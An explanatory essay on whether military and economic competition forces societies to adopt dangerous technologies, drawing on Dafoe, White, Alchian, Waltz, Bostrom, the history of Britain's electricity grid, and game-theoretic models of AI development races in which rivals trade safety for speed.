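# Technological Determinism: Does Competition Force Societies to Adopt Powerful Technologies Despite the Danger?

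## What technological determinism claims, and where competition comes in

Technological determinism is a family of views about how far technology, rather than human choice, directs history. Some determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic, others hold that it strongly shapes the societies that use it, and many hold both views. Their opponents, the social constructivists, argue that people's choices, interests and ideas decide which technologies appear and what form they take.

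One argument in this old dispute, the competition argument, is that rivalry makes groups adopt advantageous technologies even when they dislike or fear them. If one group gains a military or economic advantage from a new capability, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose ground. The best-known example is Japan, which gave up two centuries of near-seclusion after American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. If the argument is right, warning people about a dangerous technology may do little good, because they could fully agree with the warning and still build it.

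### Three questions under one name

People who argue about determinism shift between three questions, even though the answer to one may not settle the others: whether somebody will make a given invention, whether a society will adopt it, and how it will affect that society afterwards.

There is often quite a good case that someone will inevitably make a given invention. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The key ideas for training neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing power cost too much. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was bound to notice how well the ideas worked.

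Societies sometimes adopt a technology that is technically worse than the one it replaces. Elizabeth I's army replaced the longbow with the musket in 1595, when the bow was still technically the better weapon, as the medieval historian Lynn White Jr. recounted in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (1974). England had run short of trained archers, and soldiers with less training could use a musket reasonably well.

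White's best example of a technology's effect on society is the chimney. When the only fire burned in the middle of the great hall, lord, lady and servants all ate and slept around it. Chimneys let the rich withdraw to warm private rooms. No rival forced them to do this, but White thought it led to both modern individualism and a good deal of class snobbery.

The competition argument is about why societies adopt technologies. It also has some bearing on invention, because a government that fears a rival will pay for research. It has little bearing on a technology's effects, except that whatever helps a group win tends to spread, along with its side effects.

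### From Marx to the constructivists

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Whether Marx was a determinist is less clear than the remark suggests, because a strict determinist would also have to believe that machines arise without social causes, and Marx wrote about employers bringing in machinery to break strikes. Early in the twentieth century, the American economist Thorstein Veblen focused instead on how machines affect the mind. He thought that machine work trained people to stop explaining events by somebody's intentions.

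Later writers treated technology almost as an agent. Lewis Mumford capitalized "the Machine". Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the spread of efficient method into every part of life, and held that people still make choices under it, but under pressure. Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) put the question directly to historians of technology, and Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* followed in 1977.

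Ellul and Winner were less deterministic than their reputation. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) borrows a distinction from the political scientist Bruce Bimber. "Nomological" determinists believe that technology drives social change in predictable, law-like ways. "Normative" determinists believe that technology develops unchecked because societies let efficiency and profit override every other value in their decisions. Ellul and Winner are normative determinists, and Dotson doubts that the nomological kind exists much outside the popular media. He also quotes the historian Rosalind Williams, for whom the real force is "market determinism reified in a technological product". Her view is close to the competition argument, since it holds that the pressure comes from the market and only acts through the technology.

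Social constructivists wanted accounts of technology to include the people involved. They studied how particular machines developed, including the dead ends and rival designs, and found that nothing had fixed the bicycle's shape in advance. Kranzberg (1986), in *Technology and History*, retells a similar case. The engineer Charles Kettering considered his copper-cooled car engine a technical success, but it never went into production because the research engineers and production staff were at odds and the company wanted immediate profit. As such studies accumulated, "determinist" became a term used by critics. Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in one of the leading social constructivist departments, and recalls being told there that determinism was a straw man that no serious person held.

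Military historians are best placed to judge the military half of the competition argument, but they largely stayed out of the debate. According to Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, they have generally avoided determinism as a category and can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. Some opponents of determinism have come close to the competition argument themselves. An essay on mobile phones in Boston Review concludes that we are compelled "not by the device, but by others' use of the device". This supports the social view, as the writer intended, but the compulsion is much harder to resist when the others are a hostile neighbouring state rather than friends.

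### Dafoe's typology

In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe (2015) set out to rescue the subject by distinguishing the claims that the term covers. He discussed the main ones again in the 80,000 Hours interview.

"Technological politics" is the idea that people pursue political ends through design. The straight boulevards of Paris are the standard example: their builders wanted, among other things, to get cavalry to a riot quickly. "Technological momentum" means that a system becomes hard to change once people have sunk money and habits into it. Americans who built their cities around the car cannot easily go back to dense centres that people cross on foot. (Dafoe himself thinks that writers overstate this kind of path dependence, and that the winning route was often just the more workable one.)

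Another strand is unintended consequences, of which White gives a good example. Physicians at Salerno first distilled brandy from wine between 1150 and 1167, as a medicine. By the fifteenth century it was cheap, and Frankfurt had repeatedly issued decrees against drunkenness, apparently to no effect. The last strand is large-scale trends so steady that they seem not to depend on anybody's plans, such as Moore's law, the exponential rise in the number of transistors that engineers fit on a chip.

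Only the trends look like determinism in the ordinary sense, so a determinist most needs to explain them. A planner designs a boulevard for a purpose, momentum begins with somebody's choice, and unintended consequences have no particular direction. Dafoe's theory rests on the observation that scholars tend to find choice when they study technology close up, through diaries, meetings and workshops, and constraint when they study it over centuries.

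Dafoe compares the split between scholars to a dispute about waves. One group of scientists shows that wind makes ripples, and another shows that thrown rocks do. A third person notices that water all over the world is highest when the Moon is overhead, but cannot explain how the Moon could pull on water. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern because it lacks a mechanism, though it is fair to ask for one. For history, Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism, which would explain why the scholars disagree. War is rare in any given week but common over a few centuries, so a close-up study will usually miss it.

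The history of Britain's electricity supply can support either view, depending on the period studied. Kranzberg cites the historian Thomas Hughes's finding that London lagged behind Chicago because its local governments cared more about their own authority than about technical efficiency. Dafoe cites Hughes on what happened later. The local systems suited British ideas of democracy and lasted until they became too expensive and the country moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates this change to the Second World War, though Parliament had legislated for the grid in 1926.

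Still, the split between close-up and long-run studies primarily reflects how scholars work, and doesn't by itself show how history works. Close-up studies may miss pressure that acts slowly. Long-run studies tend to miss technologies that somebody considered and turned down, because these leave little trace in a chart of rising capability. Dafoe gives this second problem less emphasis.

### The open door

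White wrote in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". Critics of determinism often quote this line, but White is also often cited as a determinist because he argued in the same book that the stirrup gave the Franks a new kind of cavalry, which in turn led to feudal society. Historians have since discredited that claim. The Anglo-Saxons had stirrups before the Franks did but kept fighting on foot, which fits White's remark about the door better than his argument about feudalism.

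Kranzberg thought the saying that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter was too reassuring. He replied that an open door is an invitation. He also asked who decides which doors to open, whether the shape of the corridor inside guides where people go next, and whether they can turn back.

In reply, Dafoe grants that technology only opens the door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology as long as all of them do. Once one group uses it and benefits, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

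### Three strengths of the argument

That retort can mean quite different things depending on how much weight "forces" has to bear.

The strong version of the claim is that competition forces societies to adopt a powerful technology, however dangerous it is. People invoke this version when they say they have no choice because somebody else will do it anyway. The weak version is that competition makes adoption more likely and makes it happen sooner. Hardly anyone would deny the weak version, but it leaves a society plenty of room to refuse.

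In the conditional version, which lies between them, rivalry forces adoption only when the advantage is large, rivals can exploit it soon, no good substitute exists, and no enforceable agreement stands in the way. Dafoe's phrasing often sounds strong, but his position seems closer to the conditional version, since he accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and describes Japan's freedom to refuse as real but temporary.

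The conditions, such as the size of the advantage, exclude many cases. The first European cannon, recorded at Florence in 1326, were expensive, slow and inaccurate. The existing siege engine, the trebuchet, could throw a forty-kilogram stone at a wall every twenty minutes for weeks. White thought any rational assessor, then or for the next hundred years, would have advised keeping the trebuchet. Yet Europe had practically abandoned it by the end of the fourteenth century. White guessed that this was probably because cannon made a splendid noise and conferred status. The case counts against treating the spread of a weapon as proof that rivalry compelled it, since princes may simply have wanted cannon.

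How soon a rival can exploit its lead depends on geography as well as technology. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea gave Japan a freedom it would never have had on the Asian steppe.

Even without competition, a society may keep a dangerous technology because it has no affordable substitute. Western countries banned the insecticide DDT once they understood the ecological damage, and Kranzberg notes that they could afford to because other means of pest control cost only slightly more. India had no affordable replacement and kept using DDT, which had helped cut malaria there from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, according to World Health Organization figures he cites.

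Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow, which allowed its use against infidels, is an example of an agreement that nobody could enforce. White remarks that in the heat of war, every enemy seemed at least a little like an infidel.

### Whose danger?

In all three versions, "the danger" covers both risks to the adopter and risks to everyone, and the difference matters a great deal. A gun that bursts can kill its own crew, while a germ that escapes from a weapons laboratory can start a pandemic that also kills people in societies that never adopted the technology.

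Suppose ten rival states are considering a technology. Adopting it is worth 3 points to a state, either because it gains an edge over rivals that lack the technology or because it ends their edge over it. Each adoption also does 10 points of damage. If all the damage falls on the adopter, a state does better not to adopt, even if its rivals do. But if the damage is spread evenly over the ten states, an adopter bears only 1 point of the damage it causes and still gets its 3, so it does better to adopt *whatever the others do*. When all ten have adopted, no state has an edge and each bears 10 points of damage, so all of them would have been better off if none had adopted.

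So a private danger restrains people without any treaty, unless the stakes are extreme. For example, if falling behind means conquest, and a state counts that as a loss of 50, it will accept 10 points of damage at home. A shared danger restrains people much less, and a small advantage is enough to make them adopt the technology. But a shared danger also gives every party a reason to want an agreement, so the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce one.

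### What would count against it

One clear case of a group that had real rivals, refused a useful but dangerous technology, and held its ground would refute the strong version. But the word "eventually" in Dafoe's account makes it hard to say what qualifies as such a case. Japan largely did without firearms for about two hundred years, which could count against the strong version because it lasted so long, or for it because it ended. Unless determinists specify in advance how long a group must hold out, no refusal can count against their claim.

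If a group refused a technology while all four conditions held and lost nothing by refusing, that would be strong evidence against the conditional version. It would also be evidence against it if groups adopted just as readily with one of the conditions missing, because that condition would not help explain adoption. Both tests require judging the advantage by what people could have known at the time. Otherwise "a large advantage" would just mean "whatever people ended up adopting", and the argument would be true by definition.

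Dotson points out that belief in inevitability also has political effects. He writes that in the mid-twentieth-century United States, talk of "agribusiness" made the industrialisation of farming seem inevitable and so helped to bring it about. The historical record would look the same whether leaders adopted a weapon because they had no choice or because everyone had told them that refusal was hopeless. Dafoe has the opposite worry, that people with a naive picture of what is possible will spend their effort where structural pressures will counteract it. Dotson and Dafoe could both be right, about different technologies.

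The weak version is the hardest to refute because a single group's refusal to adopt a technology doesn't disprove it. It would be false if groups under heavy rivalry adopted technologies no sooner and no more often than similar groups under little rivalry. Similar groups are hard to find, and rivals also trade with one another and copy those they admire. Dafoe concedes that status and mimicry complicate most of the historical cases, which is why he relies so heavily on Japan.

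## How selection and imitation could force adoption

Dafoe's reply to White, that competition forces groups through the open door, depends on a process that turns one group's advantage into pressure on all the others. He takes the idea from evolutionary biology. Animals can come to fit their surroundings without planning to, because those that fit badly leave fewer descendants. Dafoe thinks something similar happens to ways of living.

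Suppose several kingdoms share a plain, and one of them starts to use good artillery. It wins a border war, takes a province, and uses the province's taxes to buy more guns. Soon every neighbour faces a much stronger opponent than the one it had prepared for. A neighbour can copy the artillery. If it refuses, it may be conquered, and the conqueror will bring guns into its territory. Or it may survive but grow weaker as merchants and allies move towards the stronger kingdom. In each case, kingdoms with artillery come to dominate the plain.

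Emulation is the copying of an advantageous practice, and it usually happens before defeat makes it necessary. In selection, groups with an advantageous practice gain resources and territory at the expense of groups without it, which are conquered or slowly shrink. Selection can make artillery dominant even if no ruler who disliked it ever changes his mind.

The sequence can also fail. The guns may cost more than they bring in, or a threatened kingdom may find a powerful ally instead of acquiring guns. Iceland has no standing army and relies on its NATO allies, so most of the pressure to keep up militarily falls on other countries.

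### Levels of selection

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes selection as working at several nested levels. His example is a new kind of art. Whether two friends start making it depends only on their own ideas, but to spread it everywhere they will eventually need money and can't have too many powerful opponents. Psychology and local circumstances are the innermost level, and culture surrounds them. Economic and military competition come next, since a way of living has to pay for itself and survive attack by its neighbours. In his thesis, Dafoe put the environment outside all of these, because a society could beat its rivals and still be unable to sustain itself on its land.

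The inner levels operate every day and the outer ones only occasionally, but the outer levels can overturn decisions people make at the inner ones. A court can forbid guns for a century for reasons of taste or rank, but losing one war can end the ban. When outer pressure is weak, constructivist explanations based on interests and ideas may be enough. Dafoe therefore treats constructivist theories as special cases of a broader theory of selection.

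Neither selection nor imitation favours technologies that are safe for the world as a whole. Selection removes a harmful practice only after it has done harm, and a danger that everyone shares equally does not put the technology's users at a disadvantage to their rivals. If a technology destroys all the groups at once, no careful group survives to replace those that adopted it.

### Anticipating failure

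Governments seldom wait to lose a war before they buy a new weapon. Dafoe explains this by "vicarious selection", in which people test a choice against a model of the world and drop it if it fails there. He credits the term to a historian of aviation, evidently Walter Vincenti, who took the idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell argued that knowledge grows when people or animals try variations blindly and keep the ones that work. He also argued that evolution has supplied safer substitutes for the dangerous trials, such as eyesight, which lets an animal detect a cliff without walking over the edge.

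Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, applied this idea to aircraft design in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so they can reject a bad shape without risking a plane and its pilot. By the same reasoning, a government can use a war game, or a company a market forecast, to see what it would lose by refusing a technology, so even rare wars could put constant pressure on governments to adopt it.

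But people have to check a model against the world from time to time. Engineers who model a plane eventually fly it, but a government that arms itself because it expects to lose a war may never learn whether it would have lost.

### Firms and states

Economists and political scientists had made similar arguments well before Dafoe. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian answered the complaint that firms cannot maximise their profits because they cannot foresee the future. He replied that firms don't have to maximise, writing that "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?*, 2023).

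Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where travellers will still be moving the next day, even though none of them had a reason for choosing that road. Moving the stations to another road would change the prediction. Similarly, a historian could predict which technological practices will survive without knowing what people wanted.

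Alchian thought that real businesspeople imitate firms that seem successful and otherwise proceed by trial and error, rather than behaving at random. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States live in anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them to protect them, so each has to look after itself. Those that do it badly suffer, and the others can see this and copy whoever does well. Waltz concluded that competing great powers would come to resemble one another, especially in their weapons and military methods. Like Alchian's, his argument doesn't require everyone to act rationally. But he was describing a tendency, and he allowed that a state may ignore the pressure and suffer the consequences.

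The comparison between states and firms is imperfect. Firms often go bankrupt and new ones keep arriving with different methods, so a market provides many failures to learn from. There are only about two hundred states, and Waltz himself noted that they rarely disappear.

### Whether the technology will exist

Alchian and Waltz assume that somebody will try the advantageous practice. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect this. His "technological completion conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. General progress keeps making neglected lines of research easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. A funder who puts the money elsewhere would then only delay a capability.

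Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might continue with science in general and still never develop some feasible technology. The second possibility is the one that matters to anyone who hopes to refuse a dangerous technology permanently. He also points out that people may obtain a capability without using it, so the conjecture, which is about invention, isn't enough to show that societies will adopt what they invent.

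Bostrom later described a setting in which rivalry could supply it, the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world also has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would act destructively. Bostrom worries that, at some level of technology, a civilisation in this condition would almost certainly be devastated. One of his examples is a profitable process that is hard to regulate and does disastrous damage to the whole world, a shared danger like the one facing the ten rival states.

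But people could leave the default condition by building much stronger policing and global governance, though they may not want to, since those carry dangers of their own. Because the argument depends on the absence of such institutions, it doesn't support the claim that competition forces adoption whatever people do.

### How long selection takes

Without conquest or copying, selection can be extremely slow. Suppose the groups that adopt a technology hold 1% of the world's resources and everybody else holds 99%, so that the ratio between them is 1 to 99. Nobody changes sides, and the ratio grows by a steady proportion *g* each year because the adopters' economies grow faster. The adopters will hold half of everything when the ratio reaches 1, which means that it has to grow 99-fold. The number of years this takes is

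*t* = ln 99 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Yearly growth of the ratio | Years for adopters to go from 1% to 50% | Adopters' share after 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 2% |
| 2% | 232 | 4% |
| 5% | 94 | 24% |
| 10% | 48 | 89% |

If adopters grow 2% a year faster than other groups, their share of all resources rises from 1% to only 4% in 70 years. The other groups would have to take a very long view to feel forced to adopt. A gap of 10% a year would put much more pressure on them, but few technologies could sustain one for decades. The starting share also matters. Adopters who begin with 20% of all resources reach half in 70 years even with a 2% advantage, so a great power's choice puts pressure on the rest much sooner than a small state's.

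Imitation can produce the same kind of curve in much less time. Suppose there are many groups of equal size. Each year, every group without the technology looks at one other group at random and, if that group has the technology, has a 50% chance of copying it. If 1% of groups have it at the start, more than half will have it after eleven years, without any group taking land or money from another. War can be faster still, since a state can lose in one summer what a difference in growth rates would take centuries to transfer. Japan's old regime fell within fifteen years of Perry's visit.

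If a technology spreads everywhere within a lifetime, slow economic selection is unlikely to be the main reason. People probably copied it or fought over it. Copying leaves more room for choice than selection does, because people may copy a rival out of well-founded fear, admiration, or by mistake.

### Usefulness and mechanism

Philosophers have long distrusted explanations of the form "societies have this because it is useful to them", since usefulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a thing to exist. Jon Elster raised this objection against G. A. Cohen, who argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that societies have the economic structures they have because those structures help their productive powers to develop. Elster asked how a structure's usefulness brings it about. Cohen replied, much as Dafoe does with his example of the Moon and tides, that people can have good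 evidence for such an explanation before they know how it works.

Selection would answer Elster if the technology caused the winners' success and the winners had some way to pass it on. The economist Sidney Winter thought Alchian had neglected the second condition. If a firm made money without knowing why, neither the firm nor its imitators can be sure of repeating what worked. Winter added that selection is weak where competition is weak.

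States also have trouble working out why a rival succeeded. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, the British and American armies added spiked helmets to their dress uniforms. Prussia also had an excellent general staff, but that was harder for outsiders to see.

### States rarely die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about one state disappeared every three years between 1816 and the end of the Second World War. Since then, conquest has almost never eliminated one. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi forces out within seven months. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported after 1945. If a state can fall far behind and still keep its territory, refusing a technology is much less dangerous than the strong version of the competition argument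 implies.

Her findings about the earlier period also fit the argument poorly. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. A new weapon might have helped a buffer state resist, but it was in danger mainly because of its location.

One reply is that states survive because they copied in time, just as a vaccinated population has few deaths. Another is that a state can lose its markets, influence or government without disappearing. Fazal herself argues that powerful states turned to replacing foreign governments once they could no longer easily annex their territory. Both replies are reasonable, but if many deaths count as evidence of selection and few count as evidence of successful copying, the death rate can't test whether competition forces adoption. A better test is to look at what happened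 to states that failed to copy.

### Fear without a rival

Wiblin raised a related doubt in the 80,000 Hours interview. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, he said, and fear of a French invasion doesn't shape how it plans its cities or housing. Dafoe replied that politicians in almost any country can still win support for reform by saying that an adversary is getting ahead.

That seems true, but politicians can say it whether or not the adversary is ahead. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its own missile programme. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The American build-up continued even after American officials knew their country was well ahead, so Soviet strength can't have been the whole reason.

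Dafoe acknowledges the objection that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness could equally explain people's behaviour. He answers that people internalise the threat from their rivals through vicarious selection. On this view, a historian who finds an ideology at work has not ruled out competition.

That is right, but the historian hasn't shown that competition was present either. Vicarious selection counts as selection only if the people who anticipated failure would have failed without the technology. Historians can test this by looking at similar societies that did not share the fear. If those societies refused the technology and came to no harm, fear was probably enough to explain why the others adopted it.

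### Britain's electricity grid

Dafoe illustrates the slow pressure of costs with Thomas Hughes's example of Britain's move from local electricity systems to a national grid. The move came before the Second World War, not during it, and with the correct dates the example fits the argument much less neatly.

Before 1914, Parliament had tried to prevent monopolies in electricity. *Security of Supply* (Coleman, 2019) describes the result as a hodgepodge of companies that each supplied a small area, on a wide range of voltages and frequencies. The First World War put them under great strain. Electricity use almost doubled, and by the end of 1918 about 95% of munitions factories drew their power from central stations. Birmingham temporarily stopped its trams in 1915 to free power for its factories.

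In May 1916 the government urged suppliers to link their systems. Few did, mainly because their equipment was incompatible. William McLellan, who directed electric power supply at the Ministry of Munitions, reported that almost every engineer in charge of a small station also objected to centralisation in peacetime because it would reduce his authority.

The First World War was the likeliest time for war to force a grid on Britain, yet the Electricity Supply Act of 1919 only created commissioners who could set up voluntary joint authorities. Very few schemes followed, according to Western Power Distribution's *World war one and the electricity network*. The Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* also notes that the commissioners had no compulsory powers.

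Britain decided to build its national grid in peacetime. A committee under Lord Weir proposed connecting the most efficient power stations by what the transmission company National Grid calls a "national gridiron", and Parliament made the proposals law in 1926. Britain still had 572 separate electricity undertakings at that point, according to The Independent's *Children of Light*, and the grid that connected them was essentially complete by 1933. The Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926* reports that it served most parts of the country by 1934, five years before the war that Dafoe names.

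Historians also disagree about the motive. Hughes thought the First World War had broken a "conservative crust" of political and economic resistance, so the more efficient system could spread. Coleman argues that governments chiefly wanted security, meaning a network with enough alternative routes to keep industry running if part of it failed. Coleman's account supports Dafoe in one respect, because air raids in the First World War had given planners reason to expect worse in the next war, and preparing for that is a good example of vicarious selection. Wartime committees had also warned that British industry would need cheap power to compete after the war.

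But of the four threats Coleman lists, only enemy attack necessarily involves a foreign rival. Strikes, sabotage and accidents could worry even a country without foreign rivals.

Hughes's work also supports a reading quite unlike Dafoe's. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system (2020)* describes the growth of electric power as path-dependent and contingent, with companies, government agencies and professional societies adding to a system's momentum. This account explains Britain's delay at least as well as competition explains its eventual change. Britain kept a wasteful arrangement for decades, won a world war with it, and gave it up in peacetime for several reasons, including rivalry. The case fits the weak version of the competition argument but is a poor test of the stronger versions, because supporters of local power stations were defending their independence and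 their jobs, and hardly any of them thought a grid would endanger the country.

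## Formal models of races in which safety costs speed

Race models are games in which rivals trade safety for speed or performance. Researchers use them to study how much danger competitors will accept to keep up with a rival, a choice Britain's electricity suppliers never faced. Most of these researchers had artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but the same mathematics applies to a race for a new bomb or germ weapon.

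### A race between two players

Suppose two companies are racing to build the same machine. The numbers here are only illustrative. The winner gets 100 points and the loser gets *L*, but a catastrophe gives both 0. If both companies work carefully, they have equal chances of winning and there is no risk of catastrophe. If only one works fast, it always wins the race, but the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If both work fast, their chances of winning are equal again and the risk is 20%.

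When *L* is 0, losing is as bad as a catastrophe. A company can then expect these points:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Company is fast | 90 | 40 |

The company does better by working fast, whatever its rival does. So both work fast and get 40 each, though they would get 50 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

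Suppose *L* is 90, perhaps because the winner will sell the machine to everyone at a fair price. Two careful companies get 95 points each, while a company that works fast against a careful rival gets only 90. Against a fast rival, care brings 81 points and speed brings 76. Care is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither company has a reason to race. The better choice switches from speed to care at *L* = 80, where both bring the same number of points.

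Finally, let *L* be 20, with a risk of 45% if one company works fast and 50% if both do:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 60 | 11 |
| Company is fast | 55 | 30 |

Each company now does best by copying the other, so "all careful" and "all fast" are both stable. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they stay together, but who may each leave to chase a hare if they doubt the others. Here a company should be careful only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will be. If *L* were still 20 but the risks were the original 10% and 20%, both companies would rush, so the greater danger makes care possible.

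Although the companies want the same prize in all three games, they don't rush in every one, which contradicts the strong version of the competition argument. But the arithmetic doesn't establish what *L* is in a real race or how large the risks are, so people who agree about the mathematics can still disagree about whether a country has to race.

### Whether an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma

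Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people call AI development an arms race without checking the payoffs. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Weapons cost 1 unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes all of the other's 10 units. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player is always better off building weapons than not building them.

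She then supposed that building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. A player who builds alone now loses 1 unit on average, so it is better not to build if the other player won't. If the other player does build, building too means an expected loss of 6, which is still better than the loss of 10 from not building. This makes the arms race a stag hunt. With her payoffs, the change happens once the chance of destruction passes 45%, and above 90% building is a mistake even if the other player builds.

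*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for the first of these changeovers. Let winning be worth *W*, let doom cost *D*, and let *q* be the chance that building leads to doom. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. A lone builder can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than 0 when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, a player would rather keep a pause than break it only when *q* exceeds 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a player can't lose to a rival who has paused.

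But losing matters a great deal if the rival is building. In this model the chance of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do, so a player who expects the other to build should build too, unless doom is certain. Showing that a race is a stag hunt therefore doesn't show that the players can escape it. Each also needs a way to verify that the other has stopped.

In another of Grace's models, a player should put all its effort into safety even though racing looks worthwhile. Each player divides its effort between safety and capability. Careless AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent does no safety work, and a player who works only on safety gives up a 50% chance of finishing first. But half of that player's safety work also makes the opponent's system safer, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The obvious objection, which Grace attributes to her friends,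 is that the opponent may not use the safety work.

The model's result also depends on whose payoffs go into the table. In a 2023 article for Time magazine, Grace pointed out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors may care very much. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that leaders who expect AI to save them from dying of old age might accept a risk that would be foolish for everybody else. If so, a country could be in a stag hunt while its decision-makers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

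Other papers challenge the payoffs that race models assign to whole countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Racing to the Precipice

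In the two-player game, a company is either careful or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be, and many later models build on it.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

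A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill counts. When *µ* is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *se*, the difference between its own success and a rival's. On the other hand, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event disaster is now likelier by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

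*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

Teams are less careful when there are more of them or when they hate one another more. If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, they take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
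|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning with a careful project, so it loses little by making the project more dangerous. When capabilities are public, a leader with a small lead over the second team has to cut corners to keep it.

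Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or to know everyone's depends on enmity (*e*) and on how much skill counts (*µ*). When teams know only their own, a very risky project wins only if *all* the teams are weak, which becomes unlikely as *µ* rises. When every team's capability is public, it is enough for the two best teams to be close in capability. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, with each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong.

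This model gives the competition argument only limited support because no team in it can stay out of the race or wait. It shows how rivalry can make people careless with a technology they are already building, but not that rivalry forces them to build it, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that they would.

### How much a small lead is worth

The best score always wins in that model, but real research involves a lot of luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 10 and 99% at 50.

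High decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, since a state gains more from each precaution it drops. When luck decides nearly everything, neither state has any reason to take risks. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when small leads count for little, because a weak state that learns it is far behind stops cutting corners. But openness is more dangerous than secrecy when small leads are decisive, because two states that find they are level will each sacrifice safety to get ahead. In one of the paper's examples, openness becomes the more dangerous option when decisiveness rises above about 6.

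Another result is that races are more dangerous still when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state bears the full performance loss from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer.

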